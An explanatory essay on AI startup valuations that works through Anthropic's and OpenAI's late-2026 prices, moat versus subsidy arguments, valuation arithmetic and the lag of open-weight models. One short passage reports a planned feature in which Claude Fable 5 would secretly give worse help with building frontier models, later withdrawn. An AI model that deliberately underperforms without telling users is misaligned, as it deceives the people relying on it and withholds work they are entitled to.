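# Do AI startup valuations rest on a durable advantage or on investors' subsidies?

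## The companies, their valuations and the two explanations

Artificial intelligence startups either train AI models or sell products that run on them. The largest have reached valuations that few businesses have ever had. In early November 2026, private investors bought shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at a price that valued the company at $1.25 trillion. Two weeks later its rival Anthropic, then about five years old, sold shares to the public at a price that valued it at $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion, depending on how the shares are counted.

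People who follow the industry explain such prices in two ways. One explanation is that the companies have, or will soon have, a moat, meaning a lasting barrier that stops rivals from competing away returns above the cost of capital (the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk). The other is that much of the demand depends on a subsidy, meaning the part of a product's cost that investors or suppliers pay instead of the customer. Sales below cost can grow very fast, but that growth is weak evidence of what customers would pay at full price.

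### Who pays whom

Frontier labs train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete with xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns. A lab has two large computing bills, one for training new models and one for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

Application companies sell products built mainly on models they buy from a lab or download. The models they download are open-weight, which means anyone with the hardware can run their trained parameters. Harvey, for example, sells an assistant for lawyers. Labs sell finished products too, so an application company often competes with its own supplier.

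Both rely on other firms for computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centers; Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design chips; TSMC manufactures them; and Micron makes memory. Google also runs an AI lab and a chip program, and owns a large part of Anthropic.

An application company collects subscriptions from customers and capital from investors, and spends part of both on a lab's models. The lab uses that revenue, along with capital from its own investors, to pay a cloud firm for computing, and the cloud firm buys chips. Each supplier books these payments as revenue, even when the money came from a venture fund's investment. A lab's sales can therefore rise simply because application companies have raised money, and the more its customers rely on investors' capital, the weaker those sales are as evidence of demand.

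Labs reserve much of their computing capacity through compute commitments, which are multi-year contracts that often require them to pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. In *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two biggest labs, Parekh (2026) put these commitments at about $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI in late November.

Some of the suppliers in those contracts are also shareholders. Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of Anthropic's final prospectus, found that Broadcom bought $1 billion of stock in the November listing and holds a lease that will bring it about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The investment covers less than one percent of the rent, so it is too small to explain the spending.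 Google made a larger commitment to Anthropic in April 2026, of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion provided at once and the rest contingent on milestones, according to Fortune (2026).

### What a valuation measures

If a startup with 90 million shares sells 10 million new ones to investors at $10 each, the sale is called a funding round and raises $100 million. The post-money valuation is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares after the round. Here, that is $10 times 100 million, or $1 billion. The investors paid only $100 million of that, and the other $900 million is inferred by applying their price to the existing shares.

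Suppose the startup took in $5 million last month. Its run-rate revenue, a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, is $60 million, and investors have valued the company at almost 17 times that figure. For a company that is growing quickly, run-rate revenue differs greatly from the revenue earned over a year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in late November by Parekh's figures, while Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the company had earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the nine months to the end of September.

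Now suppose that the computing behind last month's sales cost $6 million. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, is then minus 20 percent. Investors subsidized the startup by covering the $1 million gap between its computing cost and its revenue. But if $2 million of the computing went to people on a free plan, the startup may book that part as marketing. Its direct cost then falls to $4 million and its gross margin rises to plus 20 percent, although its total spending is unchanged. A reported margin therefore means little until one knows which computing costs the company left out. The same is true of claims about unit economics, the revenue and cost of serving one more customer or one more request.

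None of these numbers is evidence of a durable advantage. Even if the startup cut its computing bill to $2 million and had a margin of 60 percent, a rival with the same technology could undercut its price and shrink that margin.

### Prices in late 2026

Anthropic's listing gives the best-documented price. The company sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which about $1.9 billion went to existing holders who sold shares, according to Anthropic's closing statement (2026). Most of the lower figures in the press leave out the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) invested another $26.0 billion at the same price. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer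 price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

Sources from the day of the debut gave different figures for the company's total value. An Associated Press story carried by Scripps News (2026) called Anthropic a $1.5 trillion company, while Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) described it as on track for $2 trillion. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed a market value of $1.27 trillion around midday.

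All three figures are correct for some price and some number of shares. After the offering Anthropic had about 13.2 billion issued shares, meaning shares that somebody already held. The fully diluted count adds every share that the company has promised or may have to hand over, such as employees' stock options and the shares Amazon will receive for its convertible notes, which are loans that turn into stock. By Cape Fear Advisors' sum from the prospectus, that count is about 18.1 billion. Multiplying each count by the price at different moments gives the whole spread:

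| Moment | Share price | Value on issued shares | Value fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, November 18 | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| Opening trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| Midday, November 19 | $96.00 | $1.27 trillion | $1.74 trillion |
| First close, November 19 | about $97 | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| During trading, December 3 | $118.86 | $1.57 trillion | $2.16 trillion |

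The highest valuations of the first day used the morning's peak price of $114.99, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) equated with more than $2 trillion. Compared with the midday figure of $1.27 trillion, the wider share count adds 37 percent and the higher price adds 20 percent, so roughly two-thirds of the gap comes from the share count and one-third from the time of the quotation. The share count can produce a large spread even before trading begins. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that headlines ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion on the morning of November 10, when Anthropic published its first price range.

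The diluted figure is better for most purposes. Amazon's notes convert at about $3.37 a share, so far below the market price that Amazon has a strong incentive to convert them, and a buyer who ignores those shares overestimates their own portion of future profits. Private valuations also usually count diluted shares, so the $965 billion post-money valuation from Anthropic's previous round, in May 2026, is best compared with the diluted value of $1.51 trillion at the offer price.

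OpenAI's valuation comes from a private funding round and from unnamed sources. The company had raised about $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation by November 6 and might raise as much as $20 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. It had first sought at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion but lowered both targets after a sell-off in AI stocks. By November 12 the total had reached $15 billion, according to a post relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. Parekh calls the two labs roughly even in value, at $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and about $1.2 trillion for Anthropic, but the Anthropic figure is based on issued shares. If OpenAI's is fully diluted, as is usual, the comparable Anthropic figure that week was about $1.6 trillion.

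SpaceX, which includes xAI, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It raised $75 billion, or $86.2 billion including the banks' extra shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). The valuation also covers SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, so it doesn't show what xAI is worth on its own. Google DeepMind has no market price because it is part of Google.

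These prices are volatile. Anthropic's stock fell to $73.85 in the week after the listing, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). It reached $118.86 on December 3, according to *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a market report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. That is a rise of 61 percent in less than two weeks. The company's long-run prospects are unlikely to have improved nearly as much, so a high share price is poor evidence of a durable advantage.

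The listing also changed who bears the risk. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its whole life before the listing and still had $131 billion on hand. The offering and the suppliers' purchase then brought in almost $118 billion, before fees, within days. In 2023 investors' money in this industry still came largely from venture funds and a few technology companies. Much of it now comes from public shareholders, who can sell on any trading day, and from suppliers, who may accept a modest return on the shares because they also profit from what the lab buys. The suppliers paid the same price as everyone else in November, and they have little formal control because their stock carries no votes.

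### How the dispute developed

The argument about moats became public in May 2023, when a memo by a Google engineer leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The engineer argued that freely available models would soon catch up with the labs' own.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, raised a different worry in September 2023. In "AI's $200B Question", he estimated how much revenue AI products would need to bring in to pay for the chips that companies were buying. He started with Nvidia's chip sales, then about $50 billion a year, and doubled them because energy and the other expenses of a data center cost about as much as its chips. He doubled the figure again to give the companies using the chips a margin, which he set at 50 percent, and reached $200 billion. Even with a generous allowance for the AI revenue that large technology companies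 might earn, revenue fell $125 billion short. When Cahn repeated the exercise in June 2024, with Nvidia's sales heading for $150 billion a year, the required revenue had risen to $600 billion and the gap to $500 billion.

Cahn's method is rough because it compares one year of chip purchases with one year of revenue, although a chip generates revenue for several years, and because the result depends heavily on the assumed margin. Revenue has also grown quickly since. The run rates Parekh gives for Anthropic and OpenAI, $81 billion and about $70 billion, already add up to more than the $100 billion Cahn allowed the whole industry in 2024. But chip sales have grown too, which raises the revenue his method requires, and some of the labs' revenue comes from application companies that are spending investors' capital. Cahn's question concerns the whole industry, so even a full answer would not show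 which companies keep the profit.

For three years both sides argued largely from leaks and estimates, until audited accounts became available in 2026. SpaceX published its filing on May 20, which included xAI's results within those of a much broader business. Anthropic (2026), the first company to go public whose main business is frontier models, followed on October 26. Most of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 reflects the accounting treatment of convertible notes, whose recorded cost rises when the company becomes more valuable, so the loss does not by itself show an enormous subsidy.

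The memo and Cahn's essays are often cited together as the skeptical case, yet they concern separate questions. The memo is about whether rivals can copy the product, and Cahn's essays are about whether customers pay enough to cover its cost. A company can have a moat and a subsidy together, one without the other, or neither:

| | Moat | No moat |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | The company sells below cost now and can raise prices later, because customers have no equal alternative. Early losses may pay off. | The company sells below cost, and customers leave once prices rise. Growth stops when the funding does. |
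| No subsidy | Customers pay more than the full cost, and rivals cannot undercut the price. High profits last. | Customers pay the full cost, but competition keeps profits ordinary. The business survives, and a very high valuation is still a mistake. |

The bottom right cell gets the least attention. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If that holds up, it counts against the idea that the company depends on subsidy, but a firm with healthy cash flow and capable competitors can still be worth far less than a trillion dollars. A company can also fit more than one cell. For example, a lab may lose money on millions of people who use its chatbot for free and make a good profit on businesses that pay for each request.

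## What a valuation assumes about future profit

A standard formula in corporate finance connects the price of a company to the strength of its moat:

*value of the company = capital invested in it + present value of its future profits above the cost of capital*

A company with $1,000 of invested capital and a 10 percent cost of capital has to make $100 a year to satisfy its investors. If it makes exactly that, it is worth the $1,000 they put in. If it makes $200, the second $100 is excess profit and the company is worth more than $1,000. How much more depends on how many years pass before rivals compete the excess away.

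Money that arrives later is worth less today. At 10 percent, $100 due in one year is worth $90.91 now, and $100 due in two years is worth $82.64. Adding up *n* yearly payments gives

*present value = 100 × (1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.10*

which comes to $379 if the excess profit lasts five years, $851 if it lasts twenty, and $1,000 if it never ends. Two companies with identical profits today can therefore be worth $1,379 and $2,000, and the whole difference is the moat.

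A young AI company earns little now, so its value depends more on how long its moat lasts. If the excess profit of $100 a year starts only in year six, a moat that lasts five years from today is worth nothing, one that lasts ten years is worth $235, and a permanent one is worth $621.

At the offer price, Anthropic's fully diluted value was $1.51 trillion. Investors had put in about $259 billion by the end of its listing, so about $1.25 trillion had to come from excess profit, meaning profit above an ordinary 10 percent return on the invested capital. If that excess profit began next year and stayed level, Anthropic would need $330 billion of it annually for five years, $147 billion for twenty years, or $125 billion forever. The ordinary return adds $26 billion a year, so even with a permanent advantage, total profit would have to be about $151 billion a year. Microsoft made $133.7 billion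 in its latest fiscal year, the highest profit among the technology giants compared in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026). Anthropic will not make anything close to that next year, so buyers at the offer price were counting on years of fast growth, followed by a long period in which rivals fail to push its profits down.

### How much revenue a $2 trillion price requires

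Analysts usually work backward from a price to the sales a company would need. The simplest method compares the company with publicly traded ones. Gerut noted that companies in the Nasdaq 100 index trade on average at about 34 times last year's profit and 25 times the profit expected next year, so a $2 trillion company would have to make between $59 billion and $79 billion a year to justify its price now. Anthropic would have to make more than that later, because its investors want a return for waiting.

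In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) accounted for the time investors would have to wait for returns. They wrote four days after Anthropic published its filing, when reports put the coming valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. They concluded that a $2 trillion price required $519 billion of annual revenue by 2031, which is more than double Meta's current revenue and $80 billion more than Google's. By early December, Anthropic's diluted value had risen to $2.16 trillion, above the price they analyzed.

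Their stated assumptions allow anyone to redo the sum:

1. Investors want 10 percent a year for five years, so the company must be worth $2 trillion × 1.10⁵ = $3.22 trillion in 2031.
2. Technology companies in the S&P 500 trade at 21.3 times expected profit. At that ratio, a value of $3.22 trillion requires a profit of $151 billion.
3. A 30 percent operating margin, less 21 percent tax, leaves a net margin of 23.7 percent. A profit of $151 billion then requires revenue of $638 billion.

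The result is $119 billion higher than the essay's published figure of $519 billion. The most likely explanation is that the essay left out tax in the last step, because $151 billion divided by 30 percent is $504 billion. The essay also gives $251 billion as half of the required revenue, which implies a similar total of $502 billion. Using a price-earnings ratio of 20.7 instead of 21.3 would account for the remaining $15 billion. Counting fewer years fits less well, since four years of compounding gives $580 billion and three years gives $527 billion. A starting price of about $1.63 trillion would also produce $519 billion, but the essay bases its figure on $2 trillion.

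The correction makes their case stronger. The margin they assume is also generous, as they acknowledge. At the sector's median operating margin of 23.9 percent, the required revenue rises to about $800 billion.

The price-earnings ratio also implies an assumption about moats. At a 10 percent discount rate, a constant profit that lasts forever is worth ten times its yearly amount. A buyer who pays more than that is paying for growth, which adds value only if the new investment behind it earns more than the cost of capital. At 21.3 times profit, more than half of the price in 2031 would still depend on profits above the cost of capital that the company had yet to earn.

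The table below shows how much the required revenue varies. Each cell gives the revenue Anthropic would need in 2031 to justify a price of $2 trillion today, followed by the yearly growth needed to reach it from its late-November run rate of $81 billion.

| Net margin in 2031 | Valued at 10 times profit (no further growth) | Valued at 21.3 times profit (like the tech sector now) | Valued at 30 times profit (faster growth) |
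|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $2,147 billion (93%) | $1,008 billion (66%) | $716 billion (55%) |
| 23.7% | $1,359 billion (76%) | $638 billion (51%) | $453 billion (41%) |
| 30% | $1,074 billion (68%) | $504 billion (44%) | $358 billion (35%) |

The highest figure is six times the lowest. Competition would also cut the company's margin and make investors less willing to pay for growth. So Bernstein and Cummings probably understate the danger when they say that half the revenue would mean half the valuation. This is true only if the margin and the price-earnings ratio stay the same, and both would probably fall at a company that missed its revenue target by half.

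Growth of 51 percent a year for five years would be extraordinary for a company this large. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describes growth of over 100 percent a year as extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were both growing well above that rate in August. Anthropic expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026), whereas steady growth of 51 percent would give about $157 billion that year. Even if Anthropic meets its projection, revenue would still have to grow by about 48 percent in each of the following three years to reach $638 billion.

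Damodaran (2026), a valuation specialist at New York University, notes in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that Anthropic's growth already slowed in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gained market share, a shortage of computing capacity held back sales, and some businesses moved to cheaper open models. Of these three developments, only the capacity shortage is compatible with a strong competitive advantage.

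PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, made a similar calculation in June for Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion. Its analyst, Rolfes (2026), estimated in *Anthropic* that the company would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to justify that valuation. Free cash flow is the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment. If 30 to 35 percent of revenue became free cash flow, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion that year.

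For the same price and year, the Bernstein and Cummings method gives only $280 billion. Rolfes's requirement is higher because it assumes that investors want a return of 12 percent a year instead of 10, and that cash flow grows by just 3 percent a year after 2030. Those assumptions value the company in 2030 at about 11 times its cash flow, close to the "no further growth" column above. Rolfes calls this conservative for a company that is still growing quickly. The range becomes roughly $540 billion to $700 billion when scaled up to the $1.51 trillion of the November offer.

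Damodaran's August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), show that the longer the AI market takes to mature, the more revenue a company needs to justify its valuation. With an after-tax operating margin of 30 percent and a 10 percent cost of capital, a $2 trillion Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue if the market takes ten years to mature, and about $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. Damodaran repeated the exercise for the whole industry, using a combined price of $5 trillion and a margin of 20 percent. AI companies together would need $5 trillion of revenue after ten years, or more than $8 trillion after fifteen. The industry total matters for any single valuation because labs compete for many of the same customers. It may be reasonable to forecast that Anthropic will win most of them, or that OpenAI will, but both forecasts can't be right.

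None of this proves that the price is wrong. In October, Damodaran used Anthropic's prospectus to value the company at $1.48 trillion, just below the diluted value at which it listed three weeks later. According to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), the estimate assumed revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5 percent, or about $275 billion of operating profit. It also assumed that each dollar of investment would bring in three dollars of additional sales, which is demanding for a business that buys so much computing. Damodaran's range for 2036 revenue ran from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

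### Whether anyone can make such forecasts

Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejects long-range cash flow forecasts for AI companies. Phalippou, who has written a book on valuing private companies, thinks such forecasts can make sense for an electricity utility, but sees little to gain from discounting an AI company's cash flows in 2045 when the technological leader can change within months. Even if the arithmetic is flawless, the result depends almost entirely on inputs that nobody knows.

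The published estimates support this. In mid-October, the research firm New Constructs said Anthropic might be worth $144 billion, and that it would need to earn twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion price (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). Less than two weeks later, Damodaran's estimate was ten times New Constructs' $144 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis has described a $6 trillion valuation for Anthropic as a "base-case possibility" if the company continues to execute well.

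Changing the assumption about a single year's revenue can change whether a valuation looks justified. Cape Fear Advisors calculated what an investor who bought Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation would earn over ten years if, after next year, its revenue growth matched the fastest ten-year growth of Google's parent, Alphabet. With revenue of about $82 billion next year, the investor would earn 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year, less than the roughly 5 percent on a US Treasury bond. With $193 billion, the return would be 11.4 to 13.9 percent a year. The $82 billion figure already looks too pessimistic, because it is barely above the run rate Anthropic had reached by late November. Still, the wide gap between the two returns supports Phalippou's complaint.

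Phalippou calculates that a $1.4 trillion company valued at 25 times profit needs about $56 billion of lasting annual profit, which takes $280 billion of revenue at a net margin of 20 percent. This calculation leaves out the time investors wait for that profit. If it arrives in five years and investors want 10 percent a year in the meantime, the company needs $90 billion of annual profit and about $450 billion of revenue.

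Phalippou's objection works better against forecasts than against working backward from a price. He approves of valuation in private equity, where a buyer chooses a holding period and a target return, then calculates the highest price that fits both. Bernstein and Cummings do much the same, with a five-year holding period and a 10 percent target. A buyer at $2 trillion must believe Anthropic will reach their figure of $519 billion, and readers can judge whether that is likely without predicting the industry in 2045.

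Investors can also reasonably pay a high price for a company that will probably disappoint them. A price is an average of possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and one enormous outcome can dominate the average. Suppose Anthropic will be worth either $6 trillion in five years or nothing. At a 10 percent discount rate, $6 trillion in five years is worth $3.73 trillion today, so $1.51 trillion is a fair price if the good outcome has a probability of about 41 percent, even though the buyer then has a 59 percent chance of losing everything. If the $6 trillion takes ten years to arrive, the required probability rises to 65 percent.

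The argument depends on a very large outcome, though. Rolfes's June estimates of the value were $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion in the best case, $550 billion to $875 billion in the middle case, and $180 billion to $290 billion in the worst. If the middle case has a probability of 50 percent and the other two have 25 percent each, the midpoints average about $765 billion, a fifth below the price at the time of $965 billion. With the worst case still at 25 percent, the best case would need a probability of about 54 percent to justify that price.

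Anthropic argues that the best outcome could be far larger. It estimates its potential market at about $30 trillion, the value of all the human work that AI models could do, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The $638 billion from the corrected calculation is about 2 percent of that.

But a lab can't necessarily charge what the work is worth. If an AI model does a job that used to cost a customer $100 in wages, and a rival's model does it equally well, competition pushes the price down toward the cost of the computing. The customer keeps most of the $100. AI could therefore transform the economy and still leave the labs with ordinary profits. An investor who bets on the enormous outcome needs the technology to succeed and the lab to keep its pricing power, which is less likely than either one alone.

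Phalippou would reply that nobody has the evidence to tell a 41 percent chance from a 10 percent one. That is a fair point, and it also applies to confident skeptics, because the $144 billion estimate depends on unknown inputs just as much as the $6 trillion one.

### Why a private valuation can overstate what a company is worth

All these calculations start from a company's valuation. For a private company, the reported valuation can be too high even if the investors in the latest round paid exactly what their own shares were worth.

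The startup in the earlier example sold 10 million new shares at $10 each, for a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Suppose the new investors also have the right to get their $100 million back before anyone else is paid. If the company later sells for only $100 million, they lose nothing and the holders of the old shares get nothing. This right makes a new share worth more than an old one, yet the post-money valuation counts every share at $10.

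In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) estimated how much reported valuations overstated company value for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used the companies' legal filings to identify the rights attached to each class of shares and worked out what each class would receive at different sale or listing prices. They then used option pricing to find the total company value at which the newest shares would be worth what investors had just paid for them. The reported valuation was on average 48 percent above that value, and for 14 companies it was more than double.

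The working-paper version, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), reports a slightly higher average overstatement of 50 percent and gives more detail on the cause. Of the 135 companies, 14 percent had guaranteed their newest investors a minimum return in a stock-market listing, 24 percent had let them veto a listing at a low price, and 32 percent had agreed to repay them before all other investors. The overstatement ranged from 5 to 250 percent, and correcting for such terms reduced the valuations of 65 companies to below $1 billion.

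In October 2014, the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46, which gave it a post-money valuation of $6 billion, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimated its fair value at $2.2 billion. The buyers were guaranteed at least $18.56 a share if Square went public. Square listed thirteen months later at $9 a share, or $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the listing, according to Stanford GSB (2017), and the protected investors received extra shares to cover the shortfall. The listing value was much closer to the model's estimate than to the $6 billion valuation, but a company's prospects can change in a year, and one case is weak evidence for the model.

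A company's reported valuation can rise while its fair value falls. SpaceX raised money in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, by promising investors twice their money back. Its reported valuation rose 36 percent, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell 67 percent.

The study assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares, so it can't detect a round in which everyone was too optimistic. Its results also depend on how much a company's value is assumed to fluctuate. And its sample predates the current AI boom, so it doesn't justify taking a third off every AI valuation. A right to be repaid first is most valuable when a company might end up worth less than its investors put in. The $15 billion that OpenAI had raised by mid-November is little more than 1 percent of its valuation, so a prior claim on that amount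 would matter only if the company lost almost all its value. Earlier investors may have similar claims, and a guaranteed return in a listing would matter after a much smaller fall. Even so, the overstatement is probably smaller for the biggest labs than for young application companies that raise large sums relative to their value.

Public companies also use prices from private rounds in their accounts. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the recorded value of its older Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, because new investors had paid more. Gerut reported that Amazon's net income that quarter was $62.6 billion, and that $53.4 billion of pretax gains came mainly from its Anthropic investments. Gornall and Strebulaev criticized mutual funds for pricing old shares like new ones in this way. Amazon's markup has held up so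 far, since Anthropic listed at a valuation well above that of the May round.

A listing removes most of this distortion. Investors' special shares normally convert into ordinary ones, so multiplying the share price by the number of shares gives the market's valuation of the equity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two main classes of stock, A and N, with identical rights except for voting and conversion. A listing also brings audited accounts and lets investors who think the price is too high bet against the stock.

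A small group of buyers still sets the price for everyone. By Stan's figures, Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the main offering, or roughly 7 percent of those issued. The people who buy a stock at its listing are the most eager to own it, so the other 93 percent would not fetch the same price if their holders all wanted to sell.

A listing also does not guarantee that profits will reach shareholders, though the valuation formula assumes they will. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a single share with no claim on profits. A separate trust generally elects the majority of the board, and the law requires the company to weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public mission. Damodaran said this structure cancels out public shareholders' influence, but he still valued the company at $1.48 trillion.

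## How quickly a lead in models is copied

Buyers at Anthropic's offer price were counting on rivals failing, for many years, to push its profits down. Skeptics expect the opposite, because they think AI models are turning into a commodity, a product like coal that people buy on price because every seller's version does the job. The argument has three steps:

1. Rivals soon build a model that is just as capable.
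2. Customers can replace one model with another at little cost.
3. Sellers undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of serving a request.

Economists call the third step Bertrand competition. Labs usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. Suppose two labs have identical models, each spends $1 to process a million tokens, and both charge $5. If one lab cuts its price to $4.90, it gives up only 10 cents per million tokens and wins every customer. The other lab then cuts to $4.80, and both have a reason to keep cutting until the price reaches $1. Two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit, and at $1 neither recovers what it spent on training.

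A lab with a better model can keep its price from falling to its rivals' level. If its model saves customers $3 more worth of work per million tokens than a rival's model that sells for $1, the lab can charge just under $4. Once the rival's model is as good, the lab can no longer charge the extra.

Limited capacity also stops labs from undercutting each other. If customers want 100 million tokens an hour and each of two labs has enough chips for 40 million, a lab that cuts its price attracts only customers it cannot serve. Both labs sell all they can produce, and the price rises until demand falls to 80 million. The resulting profit lasts until somebody builds more data centers, and a lab with an ordinary model can earn it too. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so part of its profit may come from scarcity rather than from a better model.

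Customer loyalty may weaken the second step. The first step depends on how fast rivals can copy a leading model, and there is now more than three years of evidence on that.

### What became of the Google memo's predictions

Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated the "no moat" memo inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but wrote that they disagreed with it.

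Sernau was reacting to the leak of LLaMA, Meta's AI model, in early March. Within weeks, people outside the big companies had it running on a laptop and were adapting it for about $100. The low cost came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. A model consists largely of big tables of numbers. To adjust a 4,096 by 4,096 table directly, a developer has to train 16.8 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two thin tables, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so the developer trains only 65,536 numbers. Sernau concluded that fast work on small models would overtake the giant models that Google and OpenAI spent months training.

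| Sernau's claim in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best open models are already almost as good as ChatGPT. | They were far behind. An open model first beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. |
| Small models that improve quickly will beat giant ones. | The open model that closed the gap, Meta's Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters. Smaller models came close a few months later. |
| Customers will not pay for a restricted model if a free one is comparable. | OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined run rate of about $150 billion, but free models have rarely been comparable to their newest ones. |
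| Secrecy is pointless because researchers keep changing employers. | Rivals have reproduced each major advance, at first after more than a year and lately within months. |
| Meta gains the most, because everyone builds on its model. | Chinese companies now make the leading open models. Customers cannot download Meta's own Muse Spark, from April 2026. |

The claim about ChatGPT rested mostly on people comparing chat answers. In a test at Berkeley, users preferred ChatGPT less than half the time when comparing it with an open model that cost $100 to train. Analysts at SemiAnalysis later ran harder tests on models from that period. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averages scores for school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions, with the best result of the period set to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while Llama 2, an open model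 newer than any Sernau had seen, scored 39.9. Two models' answers to everyday questions can look equally good even when one model is much worse at difficult questions.

Sernau was also wrong about who would do the copying. The memo describes hobbyists and university groups, but the models that caught up came from companies such as Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which trained large models from scratch. Few organizations can afford to do this, so the labs are better off than Sernau predicted, but even two sellers are enough for price competition.

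### How imitation works

Much of the know-how is public. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting a model work longer on a problem before answering, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenAI turned the idea into a product, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitor, R1, four months later. A release also helps rivals by showing them that the approach works, so they can concentrate their computing on it.

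Researchers take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. Sernau assumed that competitors knew everything Google knew, and thought OpenAI was getting Google's secrets by hiring away its senior researchers.

A rival can also use distillation, which means sending the leading model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The answers already reflect the leader's expensive training, so the rival skips much of the trial and error. Vicuna, one of the open models in Sernau's memo, cost $300 to train this way. Its developers avoided OpenAI's restrictions by using conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a public website.

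Labs have few good defenses against copying. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude, and the company has safeguards against distillation. In June 2026 it went further and announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would deliberately give worse help with building frontier models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but it backed down after researchers objected, according to the blog of the programmer Willison (2026).

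When a copy is released with open weights, any cloud firm can run it and sell access. These firms sell identical products, so the price soon approaches the cost of the computing.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, which customers can use but not download. The method was to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model, then count the time between their releases. In June 2026 the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

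Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score and reports open models' average lag. Its *Open-weight models* page also lists results for narrower skills. Cloutier and colleagues instead measured how long open models took to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the models that began the current period of AI agents.

| Published | What the tests cover | Lag | Source |
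|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | General capability | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| August 2026 | Coding, web research and other agent tasks | 4.8 to 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

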